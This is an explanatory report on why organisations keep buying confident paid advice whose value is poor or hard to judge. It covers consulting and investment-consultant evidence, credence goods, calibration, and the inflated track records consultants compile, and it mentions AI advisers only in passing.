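# Why clients keep paying for confident advisers whose advice is poor, and what that predicts for AI

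## What clients buy when they buy advice

Paid advisers are outsiders who recommend decisions or forecast outcomes and leave the client to decide. Management consultants, investment consultants and economic forecasters sell advice to companies, pension funds, universities and governments, and AI systems now do some of the same work. Clients sometimes pay for advice to make better decisions. The person who signs the contract may also want support for a choice already made, or protection from blame if the choice goes wrong, and neither depends much on whether the advice is right.

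### The adviser, the client and the decision-maker

In October 2024 the Australian National University began a restructure meant to cut A$250 million from its annual operating budget by January 2026. The cut equalled 16.5% of its total 2024 spending, according to the Australian National Audit Office, the federal auditor. The vice-chancellor, Genevieve Bell, told a Senate hearing that November that she had hired a consulting firm, Nous Group. The price quoted at the hearing was A$50,000, but by January 2025 the university had allegedly spent more than A$1 million (Felice, *“People expect better.” Senator Pocock Calls for an Inquiry*). It ultimately spent A$1.2 million on Nous's advice and A$35 million on redundancies, in return for A$75 million in annual savings (Times Higher Education, *ANU council approved massive savings ‘without evidence of need’*, 2026). The auditors found that the council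 had approved the A$250 million target without clear evidence that the university needed the savings or could achieve them. Bell resigned in 2025 after pressure over the restructure and the consultants' hidden role in it, according to The New Daily (2026).

None of this shows that Nous gave bad advice. The auditors' finding about the target concerns the council, which approved it. The case is useful because the parties are easy to tell apart. Nous was the adviser: a person, firm or AI system that takes payment to recommend a decision or forecast an outcome but does not take the decision. The university was the client, the organisation that pays for the advice and bears its consequences. The vice-chancellor was the decision-maker, meaning the manager, trustee or official inside the client who chooses the adviser and whose career depends on how the choice looks. (An AI adviser, in the same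 vocabulary, is an AI system that a client uses for recommendations or forecasts, either directly or inside a human adviser's service.)

The university was the client and the vice-chancellor made the decision, but they had very different things at stake. The university paid the consultants' fee, which was less than 0.1 per cent of a year's spending, given the roughly A$1.5 billion that the auditor's percentage implies it spent in 2024. The vice-chancellor stood to lose her job. When the owner of a small firm hires a consultant and pays the bill, the client and decision-maker are the same person, and most of the trouble described below goes away. But large organisations buy a great deal of advice, and there the two are nearly always different.

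How much advice clients buy depends on what counts as advice. Source Global Research's *Sector hotspots for 2026* puts the global consulting market at nearly $300 billion in 2025, and the same firm's *Service line forecasts for 2026* (2026) projects about $315 billion for 2026. The quarterly figures in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5416* (2026) add up to about $436.5 billion in 2025 for the United States alone, but that category also includes scientific and technical consulting, so the two totals are not comparable. In the separate market for investment advice, 85% of U.S. institutional asset owners use consultants, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *In 2026, Asset Managers Have a Laser Focus on Profitability* (2026). Worldwide, Pensions & Investments' *Investment Consultants 2024 Data Report and Analysis* (2024) counts more than 35,000 institutional clients on retainer,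 with more than $37 trillion in assets.

### Why the quality of advice is hard to see

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. Clothes are a search good, because a shopper can inspect them before paying, and wine is an experience good, because the buyer can judge it after drinking it (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge reliably even after using it. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part.

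Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, restate Darby and Karni's 1973 argument that sellers in a competitive market will persistently prescribe more than the problem requires. This happens because the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and because it is cheaper for one seller to both diagnose and fix the fault, so whoever makes the diagnosis also profits from the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study consistent with this, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

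A consulting firm that finds a company badly organised can then sell it the reorganisation. *What Does Consulting Do?* (Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025), a study of Belgian companies and the large strategy firms they hire, describes many projects as starting with diagnostic work to find inefficiencies, and says that help with carrying out the recommendations is a growing part of the business.

Advice is in one respect harder to judge than car repair. A motorist at least knows whether the car starts. A company that takes strategic advice sees next year's profit, but to judge the advice it would also need to know what would have happened without it. If profits rise 5% after a restructure and would have risen 5% anyway, the restructure did nothing for profits. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026) describe this problem in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, and add that investment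 returns vary so much that a good strategy and a bad one can be hard to tell apart. Researchers can sometimes estimate what would have happened by finding similar firms that did not hire consultants, as Bijnens and colleagues did with two decades of Belgian tax records, but a single client looking back on one project has no comparison group.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, market competition pushes experts towards honesty only under certain conditions. One is that the customer can either verify what kind of treatment the expert provided or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Advice meets this condition poorly. A client who receives a report cannot check whether it contains the analysis the problem called for, and a disappointing year does not prove that the report was wrong, so it is hard to hold the adviser liable.

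Forecasts are easier to grade, at least when the adviser attaches a number. Calibration is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often the adviser is right. When a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they call 70% likely happen. An overconfident adviser states more certainty than their accuracy supports. A client can't detect this from a single forecast, because even an excellent forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten. The client needs a track record, the full list of the adviser's past recommendations and their outcomes.

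### What makes advice poor

Suppose a retailer is considering 100 sites for new shops. It already has a free rule of thumb, which is to open wherever enough people walk past, and the rule gives the right answer for 70 of the 100. An adviser's recommendations could then be poor in any of these senses:

- They are right for only 60 sites, so the advice is wrong more often than a cheap alternative.
- They are right for the same 70 sites as the rule, so the advice adds nothing over that alternative.
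- They are right for 80 sites, but the adviser claims to be 95% sure of every one, so the advice comes with more certainty than it deserves.

The overconfident adviser is still useful, since being right 80% of the time is better than 70%. But a retailer that trusts the stated 95% may harm itself by borrowing to open every recommended shop at once, or by signing leases it cannot break. If the adviser had said 80%, the retailer would have kept money in reserve.

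The adviser in the example is useless partly because they are right about *the same* 70 sites as the rule. An adviser who was right about a different 70 could still help, because the retailer could look more closely at the sites where the adviser and the rule disagreed. An adviser can also be perfectly calibrated and add nothing, for example by repeating the rule's answers and calling each one 70% likely to be right.

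This report compares advice with the cheap alternative a client could have used, not with perfection. An adviser who is right 60% of the time has done badly if a free rule is right 70% of the time, but well if the alternative is a coin toss. So anyone who calls advice poor should be able to name the alternative.

### The decision-maker's sum

Whether the advice is poor and whether somebody buys it are different questions, because the person who buys it weighs more than its accuracy. A simple piece of accounting separates the motives. A decision-maker hires an adviser when

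A + L + B > F

where

- A is the value to the decision-maker of the better decisions that the advice brings;
- L is the value to them of legitimacy, the belief of others (boards, staff, regulators, voters) that the decision was proper;
- B is the value to them of protection from blame, which they get from blame-shifting, that is, arranging a decision so that someone else is held responsible if it goes wrong;
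- F is the part of the fee that they feel, for instance through a tighter departmental budget or awkward questions from the finance director.

Each term measures value to the decision-maker personally, so the client's gains and losses count only to the extent that they affect that person.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a manager can hire a consultant for $500,000 of the company's money. Spending it bothers the manager about as much as losing $20,000 of their own, so F is 20, in thousands of dollars. Through bonuses and promotion, the manager personally gains 1% of any money the advice makes the company and loses 1% of any money it loses the company. Legitimacy and protection from blame are each worth 15 to the manager, except in the last two rows, where they are worth nothing.

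| Advice | Company's gain before the fee | A | L | B | F | A + L + B − F | Does the manager hire? | Company's gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 2,000 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | +30 | Yes | +1,500 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 20 | +10 | Yes | −500 |
| Harmful | −800 | −8 | 15 | 15 | 20 | +2 | Yes | −1,300 |
| Useless, no L or B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 | No | 0 |
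| Good, no L or B | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | −10 | No | 0 (forgoes +500) |

The manager is right to hire the useless adviser, because the purchase leaves the manager better off even though A is zero. Since L and B total 30 and F is 20, the manager would keep hiring until the advice did $1 million of damage to the company. This assumes that the manager cares about nothing outside the sum, which is not true of most managers. More generally, when L + B exceeds F, the adviser loses the contract only if the advice is harmful enough to cancel the difference, and when L + B is less than F, the advice has to be useful enough to make up the gap.

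The manager can still choose badly when legitimacy and blame are removed. In the last row, the manager turns down advice that would have earned the company $500,000 after the fee, because the manager feels 4% of the cost and only 1% of the benefit. The company does best when those two shares match and L and B are small.

Across a whole market, demand responds to accuracy, but weakly. In a hypothetical market, 100 managers all have an F of 20 but need different amounts of legitimacy and protection, so L + B is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the advice is useless, 80 of them hire. If it improves enough to earn each company $1 million, A rises to 10 and 90 of them hire. The adviser's business grows by an eighth, even though the advice has gone from worthless to very valuable.

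The inequality also determines only whether to hire an adviser. To choose between two, the manager compares their sums. If both firms offer the same legitimacy and cover, the more accurate one should win, but a small difference in either can reverse that. If one firm's famous name is worth an extra 10 to the manager, its unknown rival has to be worth an extra $1 million to the company to match it.

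L and B can be negative. At the Australian National University, the consultants' hidden role became part of the complaint against the restructure, so hiring them may have reduced the vice-chancellor's legitimacy. Legitimacy can also have value for the client, too. Bijnens and colleagues describe a version of the legitimacy motive in which outside approval reduces conflict over something the managers had to do anyway. If so, a client that learns nothing from its consultants may still get some value for its fee, and the −500 in the table is too low.

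Because advice is a credence good, decision-makers have to put their own estimate of A into the sum, and that estimate can be badly wrong, or a confident adviser can inflate it. Demand can therefore be unrelated to quality even where nobody needs legitimacy or cover. Bregolin and colleagues created such a situation in a laboratory, where 307 participants guessed the colour of balls from a mostly green jar with the help of a computerised adviser. The adviser was equally likely to be perfect or defective, and a defective one was right only half the time. The first piece of advice was free and the second had a price. With seven green balls out of ten, an adviser whose first advice was "blue" had only a 38% chance of being perfect, and its next advice would be right about 69% of the time. Always guessing green is right 70% of the time and is free, so the participant should not have bought more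 advice. Yet demand for a second piece of advice did not depend on what the first had been, and about half the participants never changed their view of the adviser.

The buyers in that room had no board to impress and nobody to blame, so L and B cannot explain the result. But it is weak evidence about real contracts. The advice cost 5 points against a prize of 500, so buyers lost little by purchasing it needlessly, and one surprising answer reveals little about quality. A firm spending real money has more reason to be careful. In the Belgian data, the median client spent about €245,000 a year on the large strategy consultancies, roughly 1% of its payroll.

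How large A, L and B are in practice is an empirical question that cannot be determined from the accounting. The left-hand side may also be missing a term. Critics of consulting suspect that managers use it to move money from workers or shareholders to themselves, which would be another private reason to hire consultants, although Bijnens and colleagues found less support for that view than for the idea that consultants raise productivity. Clients often do not collect the figures needed to measure A. When the same researchers surveyed 37 current and former consultants, they found that a notable share of projects had no formal performance measures. Most of those consultants believed that their work makes clients more productive, but only about half of the 70 academics in a parallel survey agreed.

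## How good paid advice turns out to be

Some paid advice is poor and some is very good. The evidence of poor advice is strongest for investments, where researchers can compare an adviser's picks with funds the client could have bought instead. Management consulting is harder to grade. Researchers have linked it to higher costs in English hospitals, slightly higher productivity in Belgian companies, and large gains in Indian and Mexican firms. All of these findings depend on estimates of what would have happened without the advice, and some of those estimates are much better than others.

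### Picking investments

Pension funds and endowments pay investment consultants for several services, and choosing fund managers is one they prize. In a 2011 survey, 27% of them named it as the area where their consultants added the most value, level with advice on how to divide money between types of asset. *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) tested whether the funds that consultants recommended did better than those that no consultant recommended, out of about 1,900 funds a year. It used annual surveys from 1999 to 2011, in which an average of 29 consulting firms named the funds they recommended for investing in U.S. shares. By 2011 these firms had about 90% of the market.

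If fund size is ignored, the funds that consultants recommended returned 7.13% a year before fees, one percentage point less than the others. The gap was still 0.86 points after the researchers adjusted for the kinds of shares each fund held. But the recommended funds averaged $4 billion, against $0.8 billion for the others, and big funds tend to do worse. Once the researchers allowed for size, the shortfall disappeared. They also found no reliable difference when they weighted each fund by the money in it, which is fairer to the consultants because a pension fund with a billion dollars to place can't put it all into a small fund. So the recommendations look useless rather than harmful, since a client would have done about as well with an unrecommended fund of similar size.

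Clients followed the recommendations anyway, perhaps partly because trustees wanted someone to blame if a fund did badly. A fund that gained recommendations from a third of the consultants grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. Past returns had little to do with which funds the consultants chose. A fund with the best past performance got about half a recommendation more than one with the worst. A fund at the top of the consultants' own ratings for qualities such as a "consistent investment philosophy" got over six more than one at the bottom.

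The data do not show which consultant recommended which fund, so a few consultants could have been good even though the average was mediocre. They also cover only U.S. shares, where so many professionals compete that bargains may be unusually hard to find. Thirteen years is a short time in investing, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit, but clients would gain only if that benefit exceeded the consultants' fees, which were left out. The version published in a journal in 2016 reached the same conclusion, according to the summary in CFA Institute's *Picking Winners* (2017).

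*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that many advisers believe in what they sell, although poor investment advice is commonly blamed on the commissions they earn by selling expensive funds. The study used records from two Canadian firms, covering 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. The clients were households rather than organisations. The advisers traded often, bought funds that had recently gone up and preferred expensive funds whose managers try to beat the market, both for their clients and for themselves. The funds in the advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for those in the clients' portfolios. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have by passively tracking the market at similar risk. Over 20 years, a shortfall of that size leaves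 a saver with over 40% less money.

Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that the advisers bought bad funds just so they could tell clients they owned the same ones, because the advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry and had no clients to convince. Commissions do still distort advice, according to other research they cite, and they point out that a firm could profit from expensive funds by hiring advisers who sincerely like them. But banning commissions, as Australia and the United Kingdom have done, will not change the mind of an adviser who would buy the same fund for themselves.

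These advisers' advice was very poor compared with buying an index fund, a cheap alternative that holds the whole market. It is less clear that their clients would have done better alone, because households that invest without an adviser make many of the same mistakes, and some people might not invest at all without one they trust.

### Hospitals that keep hiring consultants

Management consultants' advice has no benchmark like an index fund, so researchers usually compare organisations that spend a lot on consultants with those that spend less. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues did this in *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* for acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS). They had 495 observations over four years, from 128 trusts in 2009/10 and, after mergers, 120 in 2012/13. The average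 trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants, and all but five spent something.

Their main measure of efficiency was the Reference Cost Index, which compares a trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments. A trust that scores 110 is 10% more expensive than average. The researchers controlled for each trust's score in the previous year, its size, whether it was a teaching hospital, local prices and several other factors.

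Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 was associated with a rise of just under 0.1 points on the index, so a trust with average consulting spending would be about 1% more expensive than one that spent nothing. The researchers also measured total cost per bed, but the paper's text and tables give different sizes for the effect. The text gives an extra cost of £880 for every £100,000 of consulting, which would be trivial. The tables, which are in thousands of pounds, show costs rising by £11.70 per bed for each £1,000 of consulting. The average trust has 751 beds, so £100,000 of consulting is associated with about £880,000 of extra costs. For a trust with average consulting spending, that comes to £10.6 million a year, or 3.6% of its costs. The figure from the tables is probably right, since a later paper by the same team estimated the loss of efficiency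 at between 3.5% and 8%.

The larger figure is also hard to believe as a measure of the damage consultants do, because it would mean that every £1 in fees caused nearly £9 of extra costs. A bad reorganisation can easily cost more than the consultants who designed it, but this is unlikely to have happened on average across England. It is more plausible that trusts hire consultants to deal with costs that are already rising. Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good* includes a reply from the industry's trade body, the Management Consultancies Association, which objects that "more financially challenged trusts are likely to look to expert external advice".

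Kirkpatrick and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They controlled for each trust's efficiency in the previous year and found that last year's consulting spending also predicted this year's inefficiency. When they reversed the analysis, inefficiency did not predict consulting spending. These checks help, but they cannot rule out a problem that worsens over several years and raises both costs and consulting bills each year. The researchers also find it reassuring that their model explains 91% of the variation in the index, but much of that is probably just last year's score predicting this year's.

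Haigh (2018), an analyst of the consulting industry, suspects that the trusts' accounts record a fair amount of temporary labour as consulting. If so, a hospital short of permanent staff would show both high costs and high "consulting" spending without having taken any advice.

So the hospital figures don't show whether consulting did harm or brought a modest benefit, because a bias large enough to create a £9 loss could also hide a small gain. They don't support the trade body's claim that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend. There is also no sign that the extra money bought better care, since consulting spending was not significantly related to patients' ratings of their treatment.

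Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues went back to the data in *The management consultancy effect* (2021) and found that trusts that had used consultants heavily tended to do so again, even though efficiency had not improved overall. A minority of trusts did become more efficient. The heaviest users had relatively more managers, according to PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, so they were not making up for a shortage of them. Outsourcing and privately financed building projects had worse results when consultants were involved.

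The researchers call this demand inflation, meaning that hiring consultants creates demand for more consultants. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if large teaching hospitals bought advice every year simply because their finances stay complicated. Sturdy says in the University of Bristol's *Research finds NHS’ use of management consultants is a harmful habit* that the team does not know why trusts keep hiring. The national totals don't fit demand inflation very well either. NHS spending on consultants doubled from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014, but was back to a little over £300 million by 2018–19, if the two sets of figures are comparable. Under either explanation, heavy users kept hiring consultants despite the lack of visible results.

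### Companies that get something for their money

Bijnens and colleagues used tax records showing what Belgian companies paid to ten large strategy consultancies. They found 313 companies whose spending suddenly jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times their average over the previous three years. The average company spent about €600,000 in the year of the jump, or 3% of its wage bill. The researchers compared these clients with a control group of companies that had never hired the consultancies, weighted to match the clients' history over the four years before the consultants arrived.

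Over five years, value added per worker rose by 3.6% and average wages by 2.7% compared with the control group. Value added is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. Employment seemed to fall by about 2.5% and revenue to rise by about 1%, but both changes were small enough to be chance, and the researchers found no clear change in profit margins. The 3.6% estimate is itself imprecise, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so the plausible range runs from almost nothing to about 7%.

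It is unclear whether this was a good deal for the clients. A company that spends 3% of its wage bill on advice and sees no clear rise in profit may have paid for a benefit that went mostly to its workers. Or the workers may have gained less than the averages suggest, because average pay also rises when a company replaces low-paid staff with better-paid ones. Bijnens and colleagues chose not to calculate a return on the fee.

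Another weakness of the study is that companies choose when to hire consultants. A company with a new chief executive and a plan to reorganise might hire consultants and become more productive, even though the plan would have worked without them. The study matches the control group to clients by their past, which doesn't account for their plans. A better comparison would be with companies that the consultants turned away because of existing work for a competitor, but researchers have no systematic records of these.

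In the study's surveys, 45% of the academics but only 10% of the consultants shared the critics' suspicion that consultants usually shift money away from workers. The academics who agreed were probably wrong about these companies, since neither wages nor workers' share of the companies' income fell.

It is much harder to tell whether consultants bring knowledge that the client lacks or only lend legitimacy to what its managers had already decided. Suppose managers have wanted to close a loss-making department for years, but can only do it once a famous consulting firm has endorsed the plan. Productivity will rise just as much as if the consultants had thought of the idea. This may be common, since 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed that consultants mainly help managers push through tough decisions they already want to make. A rise in productivity therefore shows that hiring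 the consultants was useful, but not that they knew anything the client didn't.

Belgian companies were also less loyal than English hospitals. A year after the jump in spending, fewer than 40% of them were still buying from any of the ten consultancies, and about 20% were the year after that. Average spending across all the companies was then still just under €200,000, which implies roughly €1 million for each remaining client. Some of those that left may have moved to Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, which the study leaves out. It also leaves out a small group of clients with steady, long-running consulting relationships. It describes these clients as extremely large and often quasi-public, which makes them sound rather like hospital trusts.

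Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when firms choose for themselves whether to hire consultants. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. The sample was only 17 firms, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. In its summary of the trial, the Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consulting would have cost about $250,000 at market rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year even at full price.

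The owners had no good reason to do without the advice. J-PAL reports that many had never heard of practices such as daily factory meetings. They did know that other firms recorded defects and machine stoppages, but apparently did not believe that doing the same would raise their own profits.

In the trial by Bloom and colleagues, an international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant, including the control group. Only the treated plants then got four months of help putting the recommendations into practice, so the 17% gain is the effect of that help beyond any effect of the diagnosis. Plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, which suggests that a correct recommendation may be worth little to a client that can't carry it out.

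*The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) reports a larger trial with much smaller firms. In the Mexican state of Puebla, 432 businesses applied for subsidised consulting, and 150 of them, chosen at random, received it. Each met a local consultant for four hours a week for a year and paid between 10% and 30% of the normal price. Productivity rose by a modest fifth of a standard deviation. Profits seemed to rise as well, but that result depended on the statistical method.

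Social security records show that the consulting raised employment by 57% over the following five years. The businesses had 14 employees on average, so a few extra hires make a large percentage, and the margin of error includes much smaller effects. But Bruhn and colleagues cite a similar experiment with very small businesses, in which consulting made results worse at first and made no difference in the long run.

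### Why the results differ

The advisers in these studies did very different jobs. A textile mill that starts recording its defects will make better cloth even if every other mill does the same. A fund that beats the market does so at the expense of other professionals who are trying just as hard, so an adviser who looks for such funds has much less to find. The consultants in India also needed to know only what already worked in other factories, and didn't have to predict anything. Large Belgian companies probably know most of this already, which would explain why their gain was only about a fifth of the Indian one, and why the Belgian companies that started out less productive gained more.

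Differences in who hires consultants can also bias the studies in either direction. Consultants look worse than they are if struggling hospitals hire more of them, and better than they are if companies hire them when about to improve anyway. The randomised trials avoid both problems, so their results deserve the most trust. But in those trials the researchers or the government paid most of the bill, and the clients were mills that had never heard of standard practices and businesses with a handful of staff. Such clients are very unlike the large organisations that buy most of the world's advice.

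Part of the gap between the hospitals and the companies may come from what the researchers measured. In Belgium, output per worker and pay per worker rose by similar amounts, so the labour cost of each unit of output hardly changed. If the researchers had used a cost index like the one for hospitals, they might have reported that the consultants achieved nothing. This could explain a lack of improvement in the hospitals, but not higher costs.

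The difference between public and private clients may explain the rest, but none of these studies covers both. The Mexican owners paid part of the fee themselves, met the consultant every week and kept any profit, so they had good reason to use good advice and ignore bad advice. A hospital manager gains much less personally from cutting a hospital's costs. Bijnens and colleagues excluded public bodies, while Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied only public bodies.

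The broad claim that clients pay for poor advice is therefore unproven for management consulting, and wrong for some of it. Help with basic management in India was worth more than it cost, and large companies seem to get a modest benefit that may or may not cover the fee. The evidence for the claim is much stronger in investment advice, where clients moved billions of dollars on recommendations that did no better than the alternatives. The evidence from English hospitals supports a weaker claim, that the heaviest users kept buying advice for years with no sign that it was making them more efficient.

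## Why clients cannot tell good advice from bad

The hospitals that kept hiring consultants may not have known whether the consultants were helping. To find out, a client has to work out what would have happened without the advice, separate the adviser's contribution from luck, wait for the results, and allow for any advice it ignored. If it looks at the adviser's past work instead, it usually has to rely on a record the adviser compiled. Better records would help, but laboratory experiments suggest that buyers misjudge advisers even when they can see the evidence.

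### No comparison, and too much luck

For most big decisions, nobody sees what would have happened without the advice. Investment advice is an exception, because a pension fund can look up how the funds it rejected have performed. If clients struggle to judge advice even there, they will find it much harder to judge advice about a restructure.

A client with a perfect comparison still has to deal with luck. Suppose an adviser's picks beat the alternative by an average of α per cent a year, while luck moves each year's result up or down with a standard deviation of σ. After T years, the average result has a standard error of σ/√T, which is roughly how far luck is likely to have shifted it. A common rule is to believe in an edge only if it is at least two standard errors above zero. The client therefore needs

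α ≥ 2σ/√T, or T ≥ (2σ/α)²

With an edge of 1% and noise of 5%, the wait is (2 × 5/1)², or 100 years. If the edge is half as big, the wait is 400 years.

After 100 years, a good adviser still has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because luck is as likely to push the measured edge below the bar as above it. An 80% chance takes about 200 years. Telling apart two advisers whose true edges differ by 1% also takes about 200 years if their luck is independent, because both records contain noise. Over a more realistic five years, an adviser who adds 1% a year has about a one-in-three chance of trailing the alternative, and one who costs the client 1% a year has the same chance of beating it.

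Checking the results more often doesn't help. Monthly figures give the client twelve times as many observations, but each one contains a twelfth of the edge and more than a quarter of the noise, and the effects cancel out exactly. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the funds that consultants recommended strayed from their benchmarks, and put this noise at about 3.3% a year. At that level, a 1% edge in a single fund takes 43 years to detect. More bets do shorten the wait, and a client with ten such funds would need only about four years if their luck were unrelated. But managers in the same market make similar bets, so their luck is usually related, and a correlation of just 0.2 between the funds raises the wait to 12 years.

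*Choosing Pension Fund Investment Consultants* (Andonov, Bonetti and Stefanescu, 2023) found that pension funds replace their general consultants after a spell of relatively poor performance. The switch changed how the funds allocated their money but brought no significant improvements. This would happen if the poor performance was mostly bad luck, or if the new consultants were no better than the old ones.

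### Delay and half-followed advice

The formula assumes that results start arriving at once, but often they don't. A pension fund that puts money into private companies on a consultant's advice may wait a decade for the managers to sell those companies and return the cash. Until then, it has mostly estimates of what the investments are worth. By the time the actual returns are known, the trustees who hired the consultant and the people who gave the advice may have left.

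The adviser can change too. The three large consultancies that Cookson and colleagues studied increased their combined recommendations from 853 in 2006 to 2,116 in 2015, partly by acquiring other firms. A client that looks at ten years of results from such a firm is judging a rather different organisation from the one it would hire.

Clients also follow only part of the advice. Suppose a consultant tells a company to close two warehouses and spend half the savings on a new delivery system. The company closes the warehouses but skips the delivery system, and its deliveries get slower. The consultant can blame the company for leaving out half the plan, and the company can reply that the plan was unrealistic. The accounts won't show who is right. The consultant's excuse is sometimes true. In the Indian textile trial, plants that received only a diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex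 practices. If managers adopt only the recommendations they already liked, the results reflect their own judgement as much as the adviser's.

Some people ignore advice they have paid for even when following it takes no effort. In an experiment reported in *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2014), students could buy predictions of coin flips before betting on them. In each round, between 11% and 28% of the buyers bet against the prediction they had bought.

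Pension funds seem to follow advice more closely. In a later version of their paper, Andonov and colleagues report that clients of the same general consultant adopt similar targets for how much to hold in each type of asset. This makes it easier to connect the advice to the results. But fifty clients with the same mix of assets will have the same good and bad years, so together they provide little more evidence about the consultant than one client would.

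### Records that advisers compile themselves

A client that can't wait decades can ask how the adviser's earlier recommendations turned out. Investment consultants advertise the performance of the funds they recommend, but outsiders could not check these claims until the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, obtained the underlying data from three of the largest firms, which together had about 60% of the UK market. Cookson and colleagues had each firm's recommendations from 2006 to 2015, its marketing claims and the calculations behind those claims.

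The consultants claimed that the products they recommended, meaning funds and similar portfolios for institutions, beat their benchmarks by between 1.64% and 2.51% a year, with an average of 1.73% when weighted by the number of recommendations. The researchers used a database of about 12,700 products to compare each recommended product with all the others in the same narrow category, such as large undervalued U.S. companies. The recommended products returned 0.20 percentage points less a year, before the fund managers' fees. That shortfall could be due to chance, so the recommendations made no detectable difference, which matches the American results in the previous section. But the average claim was 1.93 points too high, or about $19 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio.

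Four practices explain between 54% and 71% of each consultant's gap. The figures below show how much each practice would add if all three firms used only that practice. The effects overlap, so the figures don't sum to the total.

- All three consultants compared their recommendations with market indices, not with other products that clients could have bought. The average institutional product beat its index before fees, so a consultant who picked at random would have looked skilled. This adds 0.65 points a year.
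- Some consultants counted backfilled returns. When a fund joins a database, its manager can fill in the returns from earlier years, and is more likely to do so if those years were good. Together with a small number of simulated returns, this adds 0.34 points.
- One consultant counted only products that had kept its top rating for a fixed period, typically five years. A fund that lost the rating after four years and nine months dropped out of the record. This adds 0.48 points.
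- Two consultants left out some products and categories without explanation. They counted 81% of the recommended products that were still open to investors, but only 51% of those that had since closed, merged or stopped reporting. The effect of this practice on its own is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The same methods also produce impressive success rates, without anyone inventing a number. One consultant claimed that 88% of its recommended products had beaten their benchmarks over five years, and another claimed 76%. When Cookson and colleagues compared recommended products with the median product in the same category, only about 52% came out ahead, close to the 50% expected by chance. Products that the consultants advised clients to leave also beat their benchmarks, by 0.50% a year, compared with 0.45% for the products they recommended. The data on negative ratings are thinner,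 but when both groups beat their benchmarks by about the same margin, beating a benchmark is no evidence that a consultant can pick funds.

The consultants who made higher claims did not consistently get better results, so the claims are a poor guide to which consultant to choose. Subtracting two points from every claim would not solve this, because the consultants did not all exaggerate by the same amount.

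The consultants have two possible defences. They sell their recommendations, and publishing them in full would reveal them to competitors. The funds they recommended also stayed slightly closer to their benchmarks than other funds, which some clients may value. But those funds' returns over their benchmarks were also lower, so clients got no more return for each unit of risk they took relative to the benchmark.

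Cookson and colleagues could still have missed a small benefit. The consultants charged small clients about 0.09% of their assets a year and large clients as little as 0.02%, for advice that covered more than choosing funds. An edge of 0.09% would cover the small client's fee, but at the noise level given above, detecting it in a single fund would take more than 5,000 years. Even with thousands of recommendations, the researchers could not rule out an edge that small. Their evidence against the advertised figures is much stronger, because the gap between those figures and the measured performance was far too large to be chance.

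The clients could not have done this analysis themselves. They "didn't have the data", according to the University of Oxford's account of the research, *'Shining a bright light into a dark corner'*. The FCA's *Asset Management Market Study* lists clients' inability to assess the quality of consultants' advice among the market's problems. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, investigated the same market in 2018. Its *ICMI final report overview* reports that pension trustees struggle to obtain and assess the information they need to judge their existing consultant. When the CMA proposed reforms, it reported that the chair of the investigation thought some pension schemes could be staying with their consultant for that reason. Trustees may not realise how little they know. The regulator thought the prevailing view of their ability to compare consultants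 might be too optimistic, Phillips reported in *Trustees 'overconfident' on investment consultant analysis*.

### Lucky streaks and missed clues

A client who has an honest and complete record still has to interpret it. Powdthavee and Riyanto tested whether people would pay for advice that they had every reason to think was useless. They asked 378 students in Thailand and Singapore to bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins and took turns flipping them, so that nobody would suspect the coins were unfair. Each student also had five sealed envelopes, each containing a prediction for one flip. Students started with 100 or 300 tokens and could pay 10 to open an envelope before betting on that flip. Those who didn't pay could open it for free afterwards, so every student could see how accurate the predictions in their envelopes had been.

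The researchers divided the predictions so that about half the students would get a correct one in the first round, half of those would get another in the second, and so on. After four rounds, 23 students had seen only correct predictions. The main analysis excludes 55 students who bought in the first round, before they had seen any results. Among the rest, 9% of those whose first prediction was correct bought the second, and 43% of those who had seen four correct predictions in a row bought the fifth. In each round, only 1% to 4% of students with a mixed record bought the prediction. Buyers also bet more than non-buyers. The researchers found no sign that students who did well in a probability test were less susceptible.

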